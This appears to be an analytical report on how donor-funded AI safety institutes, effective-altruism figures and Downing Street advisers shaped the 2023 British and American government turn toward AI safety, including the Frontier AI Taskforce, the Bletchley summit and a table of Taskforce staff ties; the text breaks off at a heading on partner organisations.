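# How elite networks built before 2023 shaped that year's government turn toward AI safety

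## The quiet strategy and the events of 2023

In 2023 the British and American governments quickly took up AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. In March British ministers published a policy paper that gave almost no space to existential risk from AI, which it classed as high impact but low probability. By early November Britain had hosted the first global summit on AI safety and opened a state institute to test new models, and President Joe Biden had issued an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to Washington.

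Long before 2023, a small number of donors, institutes and researchers worked on catastrophic AI risk. Most of them avoided appealing to the public and tried to persuade officials, philanthropists, scientists and company leaders directly. In this report, "the quiet elite strategy" means that approach, and "the safety network" means the people and organizations that followed it. Whether the network brought about the events of 2023 is disputed.

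Much of the network grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It began at Oxford University and first focused on how charitable donations could do the most to reduce problems such as global poverty and animal suffering. Some of its members later made AI risk a priority, reasoning that even a small chance of preventing an enormous loss can be worth more than a certain but modest gain. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

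In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation he then ran would put more senior staff time into this cause that year than into any other. He judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, he gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Tractability had long been his biggest doubt, since the technology might also be more than a century away. He overcame that doubt partly because he thought philanthropy was good at supporting a field steadily for years before it produced visible results.

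### What the strategy assumed

Karnofsky feared that louder warnings would lead to crude media coverage, which would make premature regulation more likely. He worried that AI researchers who opposed such regulation would then turn against any discussion of risk, and those researchers were the people he most wanted to win over. He also thought that regulation at the time would probably do harm, by slowing useful systems that posed few dangers or by driving research underground or abroad. He was willing to fund institutions that would study when governments should intervene, even if they argued against intervention for the time being.

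On this view, the public was also a poor audience. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, Katja Grace (2022) collected the reasons that people around her in AI safety gave for not trying to slow the technology down. One was that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, "let alone any real fraction of humanity". Another, which she took from the blogger Scott Alexander, was that campaigning against the work of people building AI would betray them. According to this argument, they were friends of the safety community, and their friendship helped to ensure that labs (the companies that build the most capable models) took safety seriously. Grace wrote to dispute these views, and she warned that she had seen only her own corner of a large community. Her list is still a very good record of what some insiders took for granted just before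 the turn.

People in the field also feared that speaking publicly about AI's dangers would start a race to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of extinction by AI to a wide readership, and it partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a critical 2026 essay in Transformer. That gave them some reason to keep quiet. The essay argues that the field "excluded the public by design", for what seemed at the time like good strategic reasons.

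All this made sense only if a few well-placed people would decide the matter. Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, supplied a theory of when that is so. He borrowed from political science the notion of an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a common policy project. Such a network tends to persuade governments when

- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
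- its members have access to decision-makers and understand them;
- respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions;
- it acts early, or in a technocratic phase of policymaking;
- it is more credible and more united than its rivals.

Belfield judged that the AI community largely met these conditions and already had access to top decision-makers. He expected this advantage to shrink as the subject lost its novelty and became more political. His "AI community" was much wider than the safety network and included groups concerned with algorithmic bias and Google employees who protested against military contracts. He worked at one of the Cambridge institutes, so his remarks on access are partly an insider's account.

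### What existed by the end of 2022

Karnofsky's methods followed from these assumptions. He began by asking 35 AI researchers outside his circle to talk, and 25 agreed. He planned to give grants to existing organisations, fund technical research and policy analysis, and pay for fellowships and other programmes to bring more qualified people into the field, which he called "pipeline building". He counted the foundation's personal connections to effective altruists and leading AI scientists among its main assets, and listed an "echo chamber" among its risks.

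The quiet strategy still involved some public statements. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI that more than 8,000 people signed, and another at Asilomar in California in January 2017 produced a set of principles that several thousand researchers signed. In both cases, experts were appealing to other experts rather than asking voters for anything.

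By the end of 2022, the network had permanent institutions. Many of the American figures below come from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

| Body | Founded | Money or connection |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Bostrom's research centre, inside the university |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, co-founded it; his Survival and Flourishing Fund gives it money |
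| Open Philanthropy | 2014, under that name | Gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Oxford | 2018 | Its founder, Allan Dafoe, went on to a senior policy post at DeepMind |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington | 2019 | $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch, $42 million more in 2021 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London | 2020 | Former civil servants set it up; Tallinn's fund is its main backer |
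| Alignment Research Center, Berkeley | 2021 | $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from Tallinn's fund by September 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety, San Francisco | 2022 | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, Washington | 2022 | Nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy for its first group of policy fellows |

One Washington think tank had received $97 million, many times what went to the small research groups that would make headlines in 2023. In Britain, the network had less visible funding but more people with inside knowledge of the civil service.

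Its reputation had just suffered badly from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous donor in effective altruism, and his foundation had been funding AI safety work. The Alignment Research Center promised to return the $1.25 million it had received from the foundation. Almost a year later, Politico was still introducing effective altruism as the movement that Bankman-Fried had made famous. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy researcher Anton Leicht judged that the affair had badly hurt AI safety.

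### The turn, in order

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed. For organisations concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the public excitement opened a "policy window", as Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, described it. The term refers to a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, so that policy can change quickly. The main events of the following year were these:

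- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with links to EA, published the pause letter, which asked labs to halt their largest training runs for six months. In the same month the British government issued its AI white paper and first announced a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- April: Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* that a race to "God-like AI" could end in the obsolescence or destruction of humanity.
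- 24 April: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary gave the Taskforce an initial £100 million.
- 4 May: Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, according to the White House (2023).
- 24 May: Sunak received the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement is in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).
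- May: The Center for AI Safety published the extinction-risk statement, one sentence that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Senior figures at the labs were among those who signed.
- June: Britain announced that it would host a global summit, and on 18 June it named Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce.
- 7 September: The Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, as a minister later told the UK Parliament.
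- 30 October: Biden signed the executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November: The summit met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Twenty-eight countries, the United States and China among them, and the European Union agreed a declaration on AI risk. On the second day Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which took over from the Taskforce with Hogarth still in the chair.

The safety network can't be credited with everything that happened in Britain, because the Taskforce came before Hogarth's essay and its first purpose was largely economic. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government's announcement of 24 April, ministers spoke of "sovereign" national capabilities, wide adoption of AI, pilots in public services within six months, and research suggesting that the technology could triple national productivity growth. They also promised safety and reliability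 and wanted Britain to set a global standard in both, but chiefly so that businesses and the public would trust the systems enough to use them.

By 18 June the emphasis had moved, though the budget was still £100 million. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research before the summit a key focus for the coming months and mentioned that AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. In November, the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave AISI the task of testing models before and after release for dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity completely losing control of AI. In Britain, then, the change of purpose needs explaining more than the body's creation or funding, and most of that change took place in the eight weeks between late April and mid-June.

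Washington began talking to the company heads three weeks before London did, and described the risks differently. The White House account of 4 May lists risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention extinction. The statement from Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, covers risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Staff draft such statements for publication, so the texts are better evidence of what each government was willing to say publicly than of what anyone said in the meetings. Even so, the prime minister and three lab chiefs jointly acknowledged existential risk within about two months of a white paper that had barely touched on it.

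### Three elites that overlapped

The safety network and the lab leaders had different aims, though press accounts of 2023 often treat them as one group. The safety network wanted governments to prevent a catastrophe. The lab leaders, chiefly Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, may have shared that fear, but they also ran companies with products to sell and had a stake in the rules.

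Another network was the Downing Street technology circle, made up of the advisers, investors and officials around the prime minister who pushed technology policy. Matt Clifford, a member, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of ambitious research. He also advised on setting up the Taskforce and represented Sunak in preparing the summit. In June 2023 he told an effective altruism conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should look for ways to join government or go there on secondment. A government spokesperson said Clifford was not part of the core EA movement, which is consistent with his having spoken at the conference. Hogarth is harder to assign to one network. He was a venture capitalist who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018 and had invested in Anthropic, and effective altruists welcomed his appointment. On taking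 the post he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

Sometimes all these people contributed to the same work. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) had authors from GovAI, the London-based Centre for Long-Term Resilience, OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. The centre then presented the paper at Number 10 to the prime minister's special advisers on AI.

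A documented tie between two people may mean a shared belief, funding or mere acquaintance. These support different conclusions, so the kind of tie has to be identified before it can count as evidence of influence. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, which its spokesman Mike Levine described as support for safety work. Moskovitz took a financial stake in Anthropic as part of a $124 million investment in 2021, though he has pledged any returns to philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, but this closeness does not establish that anyone did anyone a favour. Clifford's speech shows that he knew his audience and wanted to recruit from it.

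### What remains in dispute

People who followed these events closely disagree about their cause. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025) traced both the summit and AISI to Sunak's repeated encounters with prominent safety advocates. Leicht argued that politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI, and that people who could explain it were able to add their own proposals. Belfield, who was on the institutes' side and had watched them petition ministers for years, said in September 2023 that he was not sure they had become any better at it. He thought instead that the world had become worse.

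Who benefited from the turn is just as disputed. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licences for advanced AI, which several experts funded by Open Philanthropy favoured, would entrench a few large companies. Levine answered that rules on frontier models would burden those companies and leave smaller rivals alone. Two years later, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused the foundation of using "propaganda money" to buy a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. That charge is hard to square with the foundation's effort to avoid publicity. Both complaints could be true, since frightened voters may accept rules that suit the large companies, but they need different evidence. Sacks pointed to a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and only 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The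 poll shows a gap between the two countries but not who caused it.

There is more agreement that the network lacked strong public support. Leicht observed that most people tell pollsters they support safety rules, yet AI safety does not appear among the issues they rank as priorities. No major party had made it part of its platform either. He traced the lack of public support to an early decision by effective altruism as a whole to be an elite movement. The disagreement now is about the remedy. The Transformer essay urges an alliance with people who worry about jobs, surveillance and their children, while Leicht believes that a manufactured movement would discredit both the experts and the public support that already exists.

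## Prepared networks or outside events: two explanations of the turn

Anyone who credits the safety network with the events of 2023 is claiming that those events would have gone differently without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so people argue about the network's influence from indirect evidence.

Some people give most of the credit for the turn to the network's preparation. When ministers suddenly needed people, vocabulary and proposals, they took those the network had ready. Others credit outside events. They think that ChatGPT, alarm among the people building the technology and an ambitious prime minister would have led to much the same policies, regardless of who had been writing papers in Oxford and Cambridge.

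### The case for preparation

Leicht argues that ministers knew they needed help understanding AI, but few people could give it. Those who could supplied sound information together with a warning. A minister with no other adviser to compare them with could hardly accept the information and discount the warning. Leicht also thinks that because hardly anyone had a settled position yet, advocates could fit the warning to the listener, talking to conservatives about national security and to liberals about the power of big technology companies.

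The order of the briefings mattered because whoever reaches a minister first decides which questions seem natural, and later visitors have to argue against an existing picture. If so, briefings should stop working once politicians have views of their own, and Leicht reported in February 2025 that this had happened. By then politicians thought they understood AI better than they did, and an aide could quickly find out which side an expert had taken over SB 1047, a fiercely contested Californian AI safety bill. This decline fits the argument, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that governments changed and the new ones disliked regulation.

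Access mattered more because the people who had it also had proposals. By the spring of 2023 the network and the labs had a list of dangers to look for, early tests for some of them, and draft rules, including the licensing scheme that GovAI and its co-authors published in July. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview he gave after the summit, Clifford described visiting Beijing during the preparations and being struck that the risks his hosts wanted to discuss were "extremely similar" to those in a post on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI talked to him about autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thought the Chinese list obviously came from the Western one. Clifford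 said he did not know enough about the history to tell how much of the resemblance was causal.

He was right to be cautious. CBRN is a defence term that did not come from effective altruism, and any security official might start from it. Autonomous replication is more telling, because few people outside AI safety had written about it, but the researchers in Beijing could have picked it up from the labs' publications. The episode is decent evidence that specialists in both countries were working with categories the network had helped to develop, but not that those categories led any government to act.

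Model testing is a better argument for preparation. Six days after the summit, Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, mostly with its own staff but with a few outside contractors (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Emran Mian, the senior official in charge of digital technology, told the same hearing that the government had relied on "quite a small set of organisations", some of them small themselves, for some technical expertise. Testing for danger was therefore an established practice before the British government took it up, and few people knew how to do it. Without those organisations, ministers who wanted to test frontier models would have had to train testers first or leave the job to the labs.

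### What policy-window theory predicts

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of the policy window in the 1980s, from interviews about American health and transport policy. He rejected the textbook picture in which a government notices a problem, looks for a solution and then adopts it. In his account three processes run side by side, mostly independently of each other:

- Problems rise and fall in officials' attention as crises, statistics and news stories come and go.
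- Specialists write, criticise and revise policies for years, often with no prospect that anyone will adopt them.
- Politics moves to its own rhythm of elections, new ministers and changes in the national mood.

A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change creates a demand for action. Kingdon uses the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who will spend time and reputation on a favoured idea. When a window opens, they try to attach their proposal to a current problem. They have to hurry, because attention fades and sympathetic officials leave.

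Applied to 2023, the theory predicts that the timing of the turn will follow events, since advocates can rarely open a window by themselves. The content will come from existing proposals, since nobody has time to invent new ones, and politicians will pick proposals that are workable, affordable and acceptable to their own side. Years without success should not count against the advocates, because Kingdon thought that specialists and officials needed that time to get used to an idea, a process he called "softening up".

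Events and politicians largely determine which subject a government takes up, while specialists largely determine which options it considers. This distinction resolves much of the dispute over who "caused" the turn, because two people can disagree about the network's influence when one is thinking of the subject and the other of the options.

The theory's weakness is that almost any quick change looks like a policy window afterwards, so it explains 2023 only to the extent that it rules something out. The theory would be doubtful if ministers had made existential risk a priority before anything dramatic happened in AI, or had invented their institute from nothing over the summer.

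### The case for events and politicians

Belfield's objection, in its strongest form, is that a constant cause cannot explain a sudden change. The institutes lobbied on pandemics, nuclear war and AI in much the same way in 2023 as before, but this time ministers listened.

This rules out the idea that lobbying alone was enough. It does not show that the lobbying was useless, since a condition that was present for years can still be necessary for the result. Belfield was also speaking in September 2023, when critics were accusing the institutes of excessive influence over government policy, so he had a reason to play that influence down. Clifford, the adviser closest to the subject, gives him some independent support. He told the effective altruism conference in London that June that most people working in policy did not know the arguments about AI risk that nearly everyone in his audience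 knew, which suggests he had seen little sign that years of briefing had prepared the civil service.

Sunak's own recollection leaves out the institutes. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) traces AISI to his 2023 meeting as prime minister with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. He recalled them saying that AI systems were improving ever faster, that this would matter greatly for the state, work and national security, and that even they had not expected such speed. People tend to simplify events when recalling them three years later, and by 2026 other countries were copying the institute, so Sunak had every reason to remember its founding as a decision made by leaders in a meeting. Even so, his account undercuts one detail of Leicht's. Scarce expertise did give the first people to explain AI unusual influence, but the people Sunak remembers explaining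 it to him ran the companies.

Clifford told ChinaTalk that much of what happened in 2023 resulted from Sunak's belief that there was limited time to act and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. He explained the urgency to MPs by saying that GPT-4 had cost a rumoured $60 million to train, and that he expected models in 2024 with ten to a hundred times that investment behind them. Nobody, including their makers, could say in advance what those models would be able to do. Clifford was praising a man he had worked for, and he left out his own role. New Electronics' *UK government announces £100m investment in AI foundation models* reported that, when the Taskforce launched, he was advising Sunak and the technology secretary on its development until they found a chair.

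Sunak also had motives that didn't depend on any institute. *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023), a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, pointed out that the prime minister might have less than a year left in office and faced plenty of trouble at home. Leading the world's response to AI could have been his best chance of a legacy, and perhaps a welcome distraction. Gill still advised readers to take Sunak at his word that the subject mattered, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. The wish for a legacy or a distraction explains why a prime minister would want a grand international project, but not why he chose catastrophic risk as its subject rather than, say, AI in hospitals. For him to choose that subject, somebody had to persuade him that the risk was real and that Britain could lead on it.

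### Another way into Downing Street

That persuasion could have come from outside the safety network. James Phillips was one of the "weirdos and misfits" whom Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, recruited to work in Number 10. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalled that his team often talked to researchers at the AI companies and grew worried by what they heard. The researchers believed they were much closer to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened of systems they could neither predict nor control.

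In June 2023 Phillips was a lead author of *A New National Purpose*, a report for Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader. The report argued that the government's usual sources of advice had failed, because no advisory body had picked up the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was headline news (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). It also argued that most of the expertise was inside the companies, so ministers should dissolve the AI Council, their panel of outside advisers, and give priority to what the leading technology companies could tell them.

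The report's central proposal was a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. It would

- test and interpret the most capable models, and work out which tests were the right ones;
- keep the government's understanding close to the frontier without pushing the frontier forward;
- fund research into kinds of AI that people could more easily interpret and control;
- in time, become the "brain" of a British and then an international regulator.

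A technical expert would run it, perhaps the leader of a frontier lab. Companies would pledge to hand over the code and details of their models, and the law might later compel them to. Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted Britain to seek a loose agreement on principles with every country, including China. They listed existential risk last among six kinds of danger, and they warned that Britain's chance to lead would soon pass.

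Much of this happened within five months. Britain built a state body to test frontier models, staffed it with technical experts and invited China to Bletchley. The New York Times noted that the institute has no regulatory power, so it is roughly equivalent to Sentinel without the regulatory role.

When Hogarth became chair, the UK government described the AI Taskforce as modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit under Kate Bingham that secured Britain's Covid vaccines, with "the same agility and delegated authority". Macon-Cooney and colleagues asked for the same freedoms, and for a chair who reported directly to the prime minister. They noted that Bingham's team had a clear goal from the start, while the AI team would first have to find out what its problem was, and their report advised ministers not to fix its mission too early. Hogarth soon found that a well-funded body without a settled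 mission is easy to redirect.

The institutional design in this route plainly came from British government and the pandemic, but the reasons for alarm are harder to separate from the network. Macon-Cooney and colleagues described existential risk as the danger that badly aligned systems, smarter than humans, would seize control in pursuit of their objectives, which is very close to the argument Bostrom had made famous in 2014. On misuse, they linked to a page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Some of the frightened researchers may have learned their fears from the same literature. Phillips's story is therefore good evidence that the alarm could reach Number 10 without the institutes' help, but much weaker evidence that it had arisen without them.

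### What the dates show

British ministers had made commitments on long-term AI risk before ChatGPT existed. In the *National AI Strategy* (2021), they promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine with broadly human abilities whose goals differ from those of its makers. They gave the Office for AI, a policy unit, the job of coordinating an assessment of long-term risks across government. They also promised to work with national security officials and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The passage comes at the very end of the governance chapter, after pages about technical standards and public procurement. Ministers gave it no budget or new team, but someone in government had wanted it included. It also counts against the claim by Macon-Cooney and colleagues that the government's latest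 AI strategy made "little to no mention" of such things.

The white paper that the strategy had promised for early 2022 appeared in March 2023, and it gave the subject less attention. The UK government mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence only once, in a box on risk assessment, as an example of what a proposed central unit might monitor. It put AI biosecurity risks in the same low-probability category, and warned elsewhere that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. The network had grown in the meantime, with new institutes and money from new funders, yet its main concern had become less prominent in official policy. If lobbying had been driving the government, that concern should have become more prominent. This is the strongest evidence in the British record against the simple form of the preparation account.

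The white paper is almost as hard to reconcile with the view that ChatGPT caused the turn. The chatbot had been public for four months when the paper appeared. Officials draft such documents slowly, so this one partly reflects what they thought in 2022, but the Taskforce was a new decision and it pointed in the same direction. In April, The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) reported it as a plan for national sovereignty and competitiveness. Phillips wrote that October that concern about the speed of progress lay behind the Taskforce. Either officials had fears that they left out of the announcement, or he was attributing to the spring decision a purpose that the Taskforce acquired in the summer. In either case, ministers' first public response to powerful language models was to seek British ones.

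Hogarth's essay, weeks of argument over the pause letter, and conversations between governments and the heads of the labs all came between the white paper and 24 May. In its statement of 24 May, the UK government acknowledged "existential threats" and announced that the Taskforce would advance approaches to AI safety that would inform international ones. Hogarth was appointed almost four weeks later, so he cannot have begun the change, though he may have taken it much further. The extinction-risk statement cannot explain the wording either, because it came out a few days after the meeting.

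The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), part of the safety network, dated the change in the same way. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), CLTR welcomed much of the government's March white paper, then listed heightened concern about "societal-scale risks from AI" among the major developments since. CLTR had been working on extreme risks for three years, but it treated the heightened concern as new.

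Sunak's public explanation hardly varied after that. At London Tech Week on 12 June, he said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", according to City AM's *AI doesn’t respect national borders so Britain must lead on global safety*. He wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, partly for commercial reasons. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) argued that the country had to act quickly to remain one of the world's tech capitals.

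By October, Sunak was reading the extinction-risk statement aloud. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he attributed it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts and argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks. He hedged more than press coverage at the time might suggest, calling loss of control an unlikely and extreme case, telling people not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledging that some experts thought it would never happen.

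In both speeches, Sunak cited the people building AI and the scientists, but no institute. This supports the events account as a description of what he thought he was responding to. The evidence is limited, though, because the quiet strategy worked by getting credible people to speak. Organisations in or close to the network published both the sentence that Sunak read out and the pause letter. Some of the outside events of 2023 were therefore the network's own work, and a politician could be impressed by hundreds of famous names without asking who had collected them.

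Sunak turned down several ideas that were circulating that summer, including licences for frontier models, compulsory tests and a UN treaty on the most urgent dangers. He chose an institute, a non-binding declaration and voluntary access for testers, and asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Kingdon's theory predicts this sort of selection. Specialists had already prepared the options, and a Conservative prime minister picked those that cost little and offended few people in his party.

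### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The letters, the lab meetings and the new models all arrived within weeks of each other, so the dates narrow the question but don't settle it. Another test is where the people who built the Taskforce came from. If preparation was decisive, they should have come disproportionately from organisations the network funded, and ministers should have struggled to fill the posts from anywhere else. If they came mostly from universities, labs and the intelligence services, the network was one source of recruits among several. Mian told MPs that the new experts came from universities and industry, but this leaves the matter open because a professor or an engineer may have had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The recruits' backgrounds can explain what the institute became, but not why Sunak wanted it, because the change was already visible in May, before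 the summer recruits joined.

The organisers' influence on the scientists who signed the public statements depends on what those scientists would have done if nobody had sent them a statement to sign. Researchers who were shaken by GPT-4 and already telling journalists so would have reached ministers anyway. The evidence for the organisers' influence comes from researchers who had kept the same worry private for years and spoke up only when a short, respectable statement arrived by email. The two groups can be distinguished by when each person began to worry, when the organisers contacted them, and when they first spoke in public.

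London and Washington got ChatGPT on the same day. If outside events explained nearly all of the turn, the two governments should have reacted alike, allowing for their different politics. If preparation did, the richer network should have had more effect. The network had far more money in Washington, yet after meeting the lab chiefs, Downing Street mentioned extinction and the White House did not. London's advantages were a prime minister who had adopted the subject, a short chain of command and a leading lab in the city. Clifford told ChinaTalk that having DeepMind there had been "very significant", partly because it gave politicians access to Hassabis.

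The events account has trouble explaining why governments responded differently to the same news. ChatGPT was news everywhere, but Clifford was surprised to find how few countries had considered what AI would do to them, and how far ahead Britain was in building expertise inside the state. Gill observed that, less than a week before the summit, Vice President Harris had only just confirmed that she would come, and the president of the European Commission had not confirmed at all. But Britain and the United States had both leading labs and safety institutes, so their example cannot show which of the two made the difference. A cleaner comparison would need a country with a frontier lab and no safety institutes, or the reverse.

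### Necessary but not sufficient

To call the networks' preparation "necessary but not sufficient" is a stricter claim than the common conclusion that "both mattered," which commits nobody to a specific view. It holds that preparation without the shock of 2023 would have achieved very little, and that the shock without the preparation would not have produced this turn. The two causes multiply, so if either is zero, the result is zero. If they added up instead, the shock would have moved a government that had never heard of the network part of the way, and the network would have made some progress in a world without ChatGPT.

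There is good evidence that preparation alone was not enough. After years of work, the network had obtained only a page in the 2021 strategy and half a sentence in the white paper, and it had not secured an institution.

Whether the network was necessary is harder to show, because that depends on what Britain would have done without it. The closest evidence is the Taskforce as ministers launched it in April 2023, before safety became its main work. This evidence is imperfect, because Clifford was already advising and the pause letter had been in the news for a month. But it suggests that the British state's default response to ChatGPT was industrial policy.

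A convincing case that the network was necessary would first have to specify what it was necessary for. Some government action on AI safety would very probably have happened anyway, given public worry about bias, fraud and disinformation. A state institute that was testing frontier models for catastrophic risks by the end of 2023 is a far more specific result, and more likely to have depended on people who had spent years thinking about those risks. The case would also have to show that nobody else could have taken the network's place. The labs had fears and tests of their own, Phillips and his co-authors had a plan for a laboratory, and the intelligence agencies knew about weapons. If any of them would have brought Sunak much the same proposal by the following spring, then the network only brought the institute about sooner. Because public speeches cannot settle this, the case would need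 drafts, minutes and emails that trace a particular idea from a particular institute into a decision, along with testimony from officials about the other options available.

Acting early may have mattered a great deal, however. Clifford told ChinaTalk that China had been willing to sign the Bletchley declaration partly because it felt far behind in AI that autumn, when American export controls on chips seemed to be working. Its confidence recovered within a few months. He was not sure the countries would have agreed even on that thin text if the summit had been in May 2024, though he wondered whether he was being too pessimistic. If opportunities pass that quickly, an adviser who brings a decision forward by six months can determine whether it happens at all.

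## Where the people in the British Taskforce and institute came from

Ian Hogarth ran the Taskforce like a start-up and published updates like those start-ups send to investors, one on 7 September 2023 and another on 30 October. In each, he named new staff, advisers and partner organisations, so readers can count how many came from the safety network, at least among those he chose to name.

### The people Hogarth named

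The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) introduced seven advisers, a director and its early researchers in its first progress report, and added two senior researchers in its October report. The table below covers all of them and Hogarth, but leaves out people who worked on Taskforce projects while employed by a partner.

A "close" tie means the person had publicly warned of catastrophe from AI, worked on that danger, or received money for such work from one of the network's funders. A "loose" tie is indirect, through someone such as a supervisor or an employer's early donor, or consists only of a speaking invitation. "None found" means the official reports and press coverage of the time mentioned no tie. Searching every funder's grant list might change an entry or two.

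| Person | Post | Earlier career | Tie to the safety network | Entry in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Researcher and policy adviser in the technology department | Doctoral student | Loose: Krueger supervised his doctorate | April |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology founder and investor | Close: belief, stated in his *Financial Times* essay | 18 June |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Ran the prime minister's domestic private office | None found | By 7 September |
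| Yarin Gal | Research director | Machine-learning professor, Oxford | None found | By 7 September |
| David Krueger | Researcher | Machine-learning professor, Cambridge | Close: $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy; calls himself "EA-adjacent" | By 7 September |
| Divya Siddarth | Researcher on secondment | Co-founder, Collective Intelligence Project | Loose: FTX money helped to start the project | By 7 September |
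| Saffron Huang | Researcher on secondment | Co-founder, Collective Intelligence Project | Loose: as for Siddarth | By 7 September |
| Jade Leung | Researcher on safety and governance | Led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence | Close: her own earlier work | October |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director | Head of Humane Intelligence; earlier led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | None found | October |
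| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser | Deep-learning pioneer, Montreal | Close: belief; signed the pause letter | By 7 September |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser | Co-founder, Alignment Research Center; earlier at OpenAI | Close: employer and grants | By 7 September |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisers | Investor; chair of the state research funder ARIA | Loose: spoke at an EA conference | By 7 September |
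| Anne Keast-Butler | Adviser | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | None found | By 7 September |
| Matt Collins | Adviser | Deputy national security adviser | None found | By 7 September |
| Alex van Someren | Adviser | Chief scientific adviser for national security | None found | By 7 September |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Adviser | Family doctor; chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | None found | By 7 September |

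Nine of these 16 people were AI researchers, including Bengio and Christiano. Four of the nine had close ties to the network and three had loose ties. The other seven were officials, security chiefs, investors and a doctor. Only Hogarth among them had a close tie, so the network was nearly absent from the administrative and security posts.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a tie. If a publicly stated belief isn't enough, Hogarth and Bengio drop out, and only Krueger, Leung and Christiano still have close ties. If any connection will do, the total is nine. Clifford is the weakest of those nine cases, since he belonged to the Downing Street technology circle and his only recorded link to EA in 2023 was as a speaker. (He later went to work for a lab, and in September 2026 he resigned as ARIA's chair over his role at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford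 resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).)

Hogarth did not name most of the junior researchers, but he said some had worked at Microsoft, DeepMind and three safety organisations (Redwood Research, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Center for AI Safety). He gave no headcount, so the list doesn't show what share came from each. It does include safety non-profits, which Emran Mian left out when he told MPs that the experts came from universities and industry.

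### The partner organisations

By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partners.

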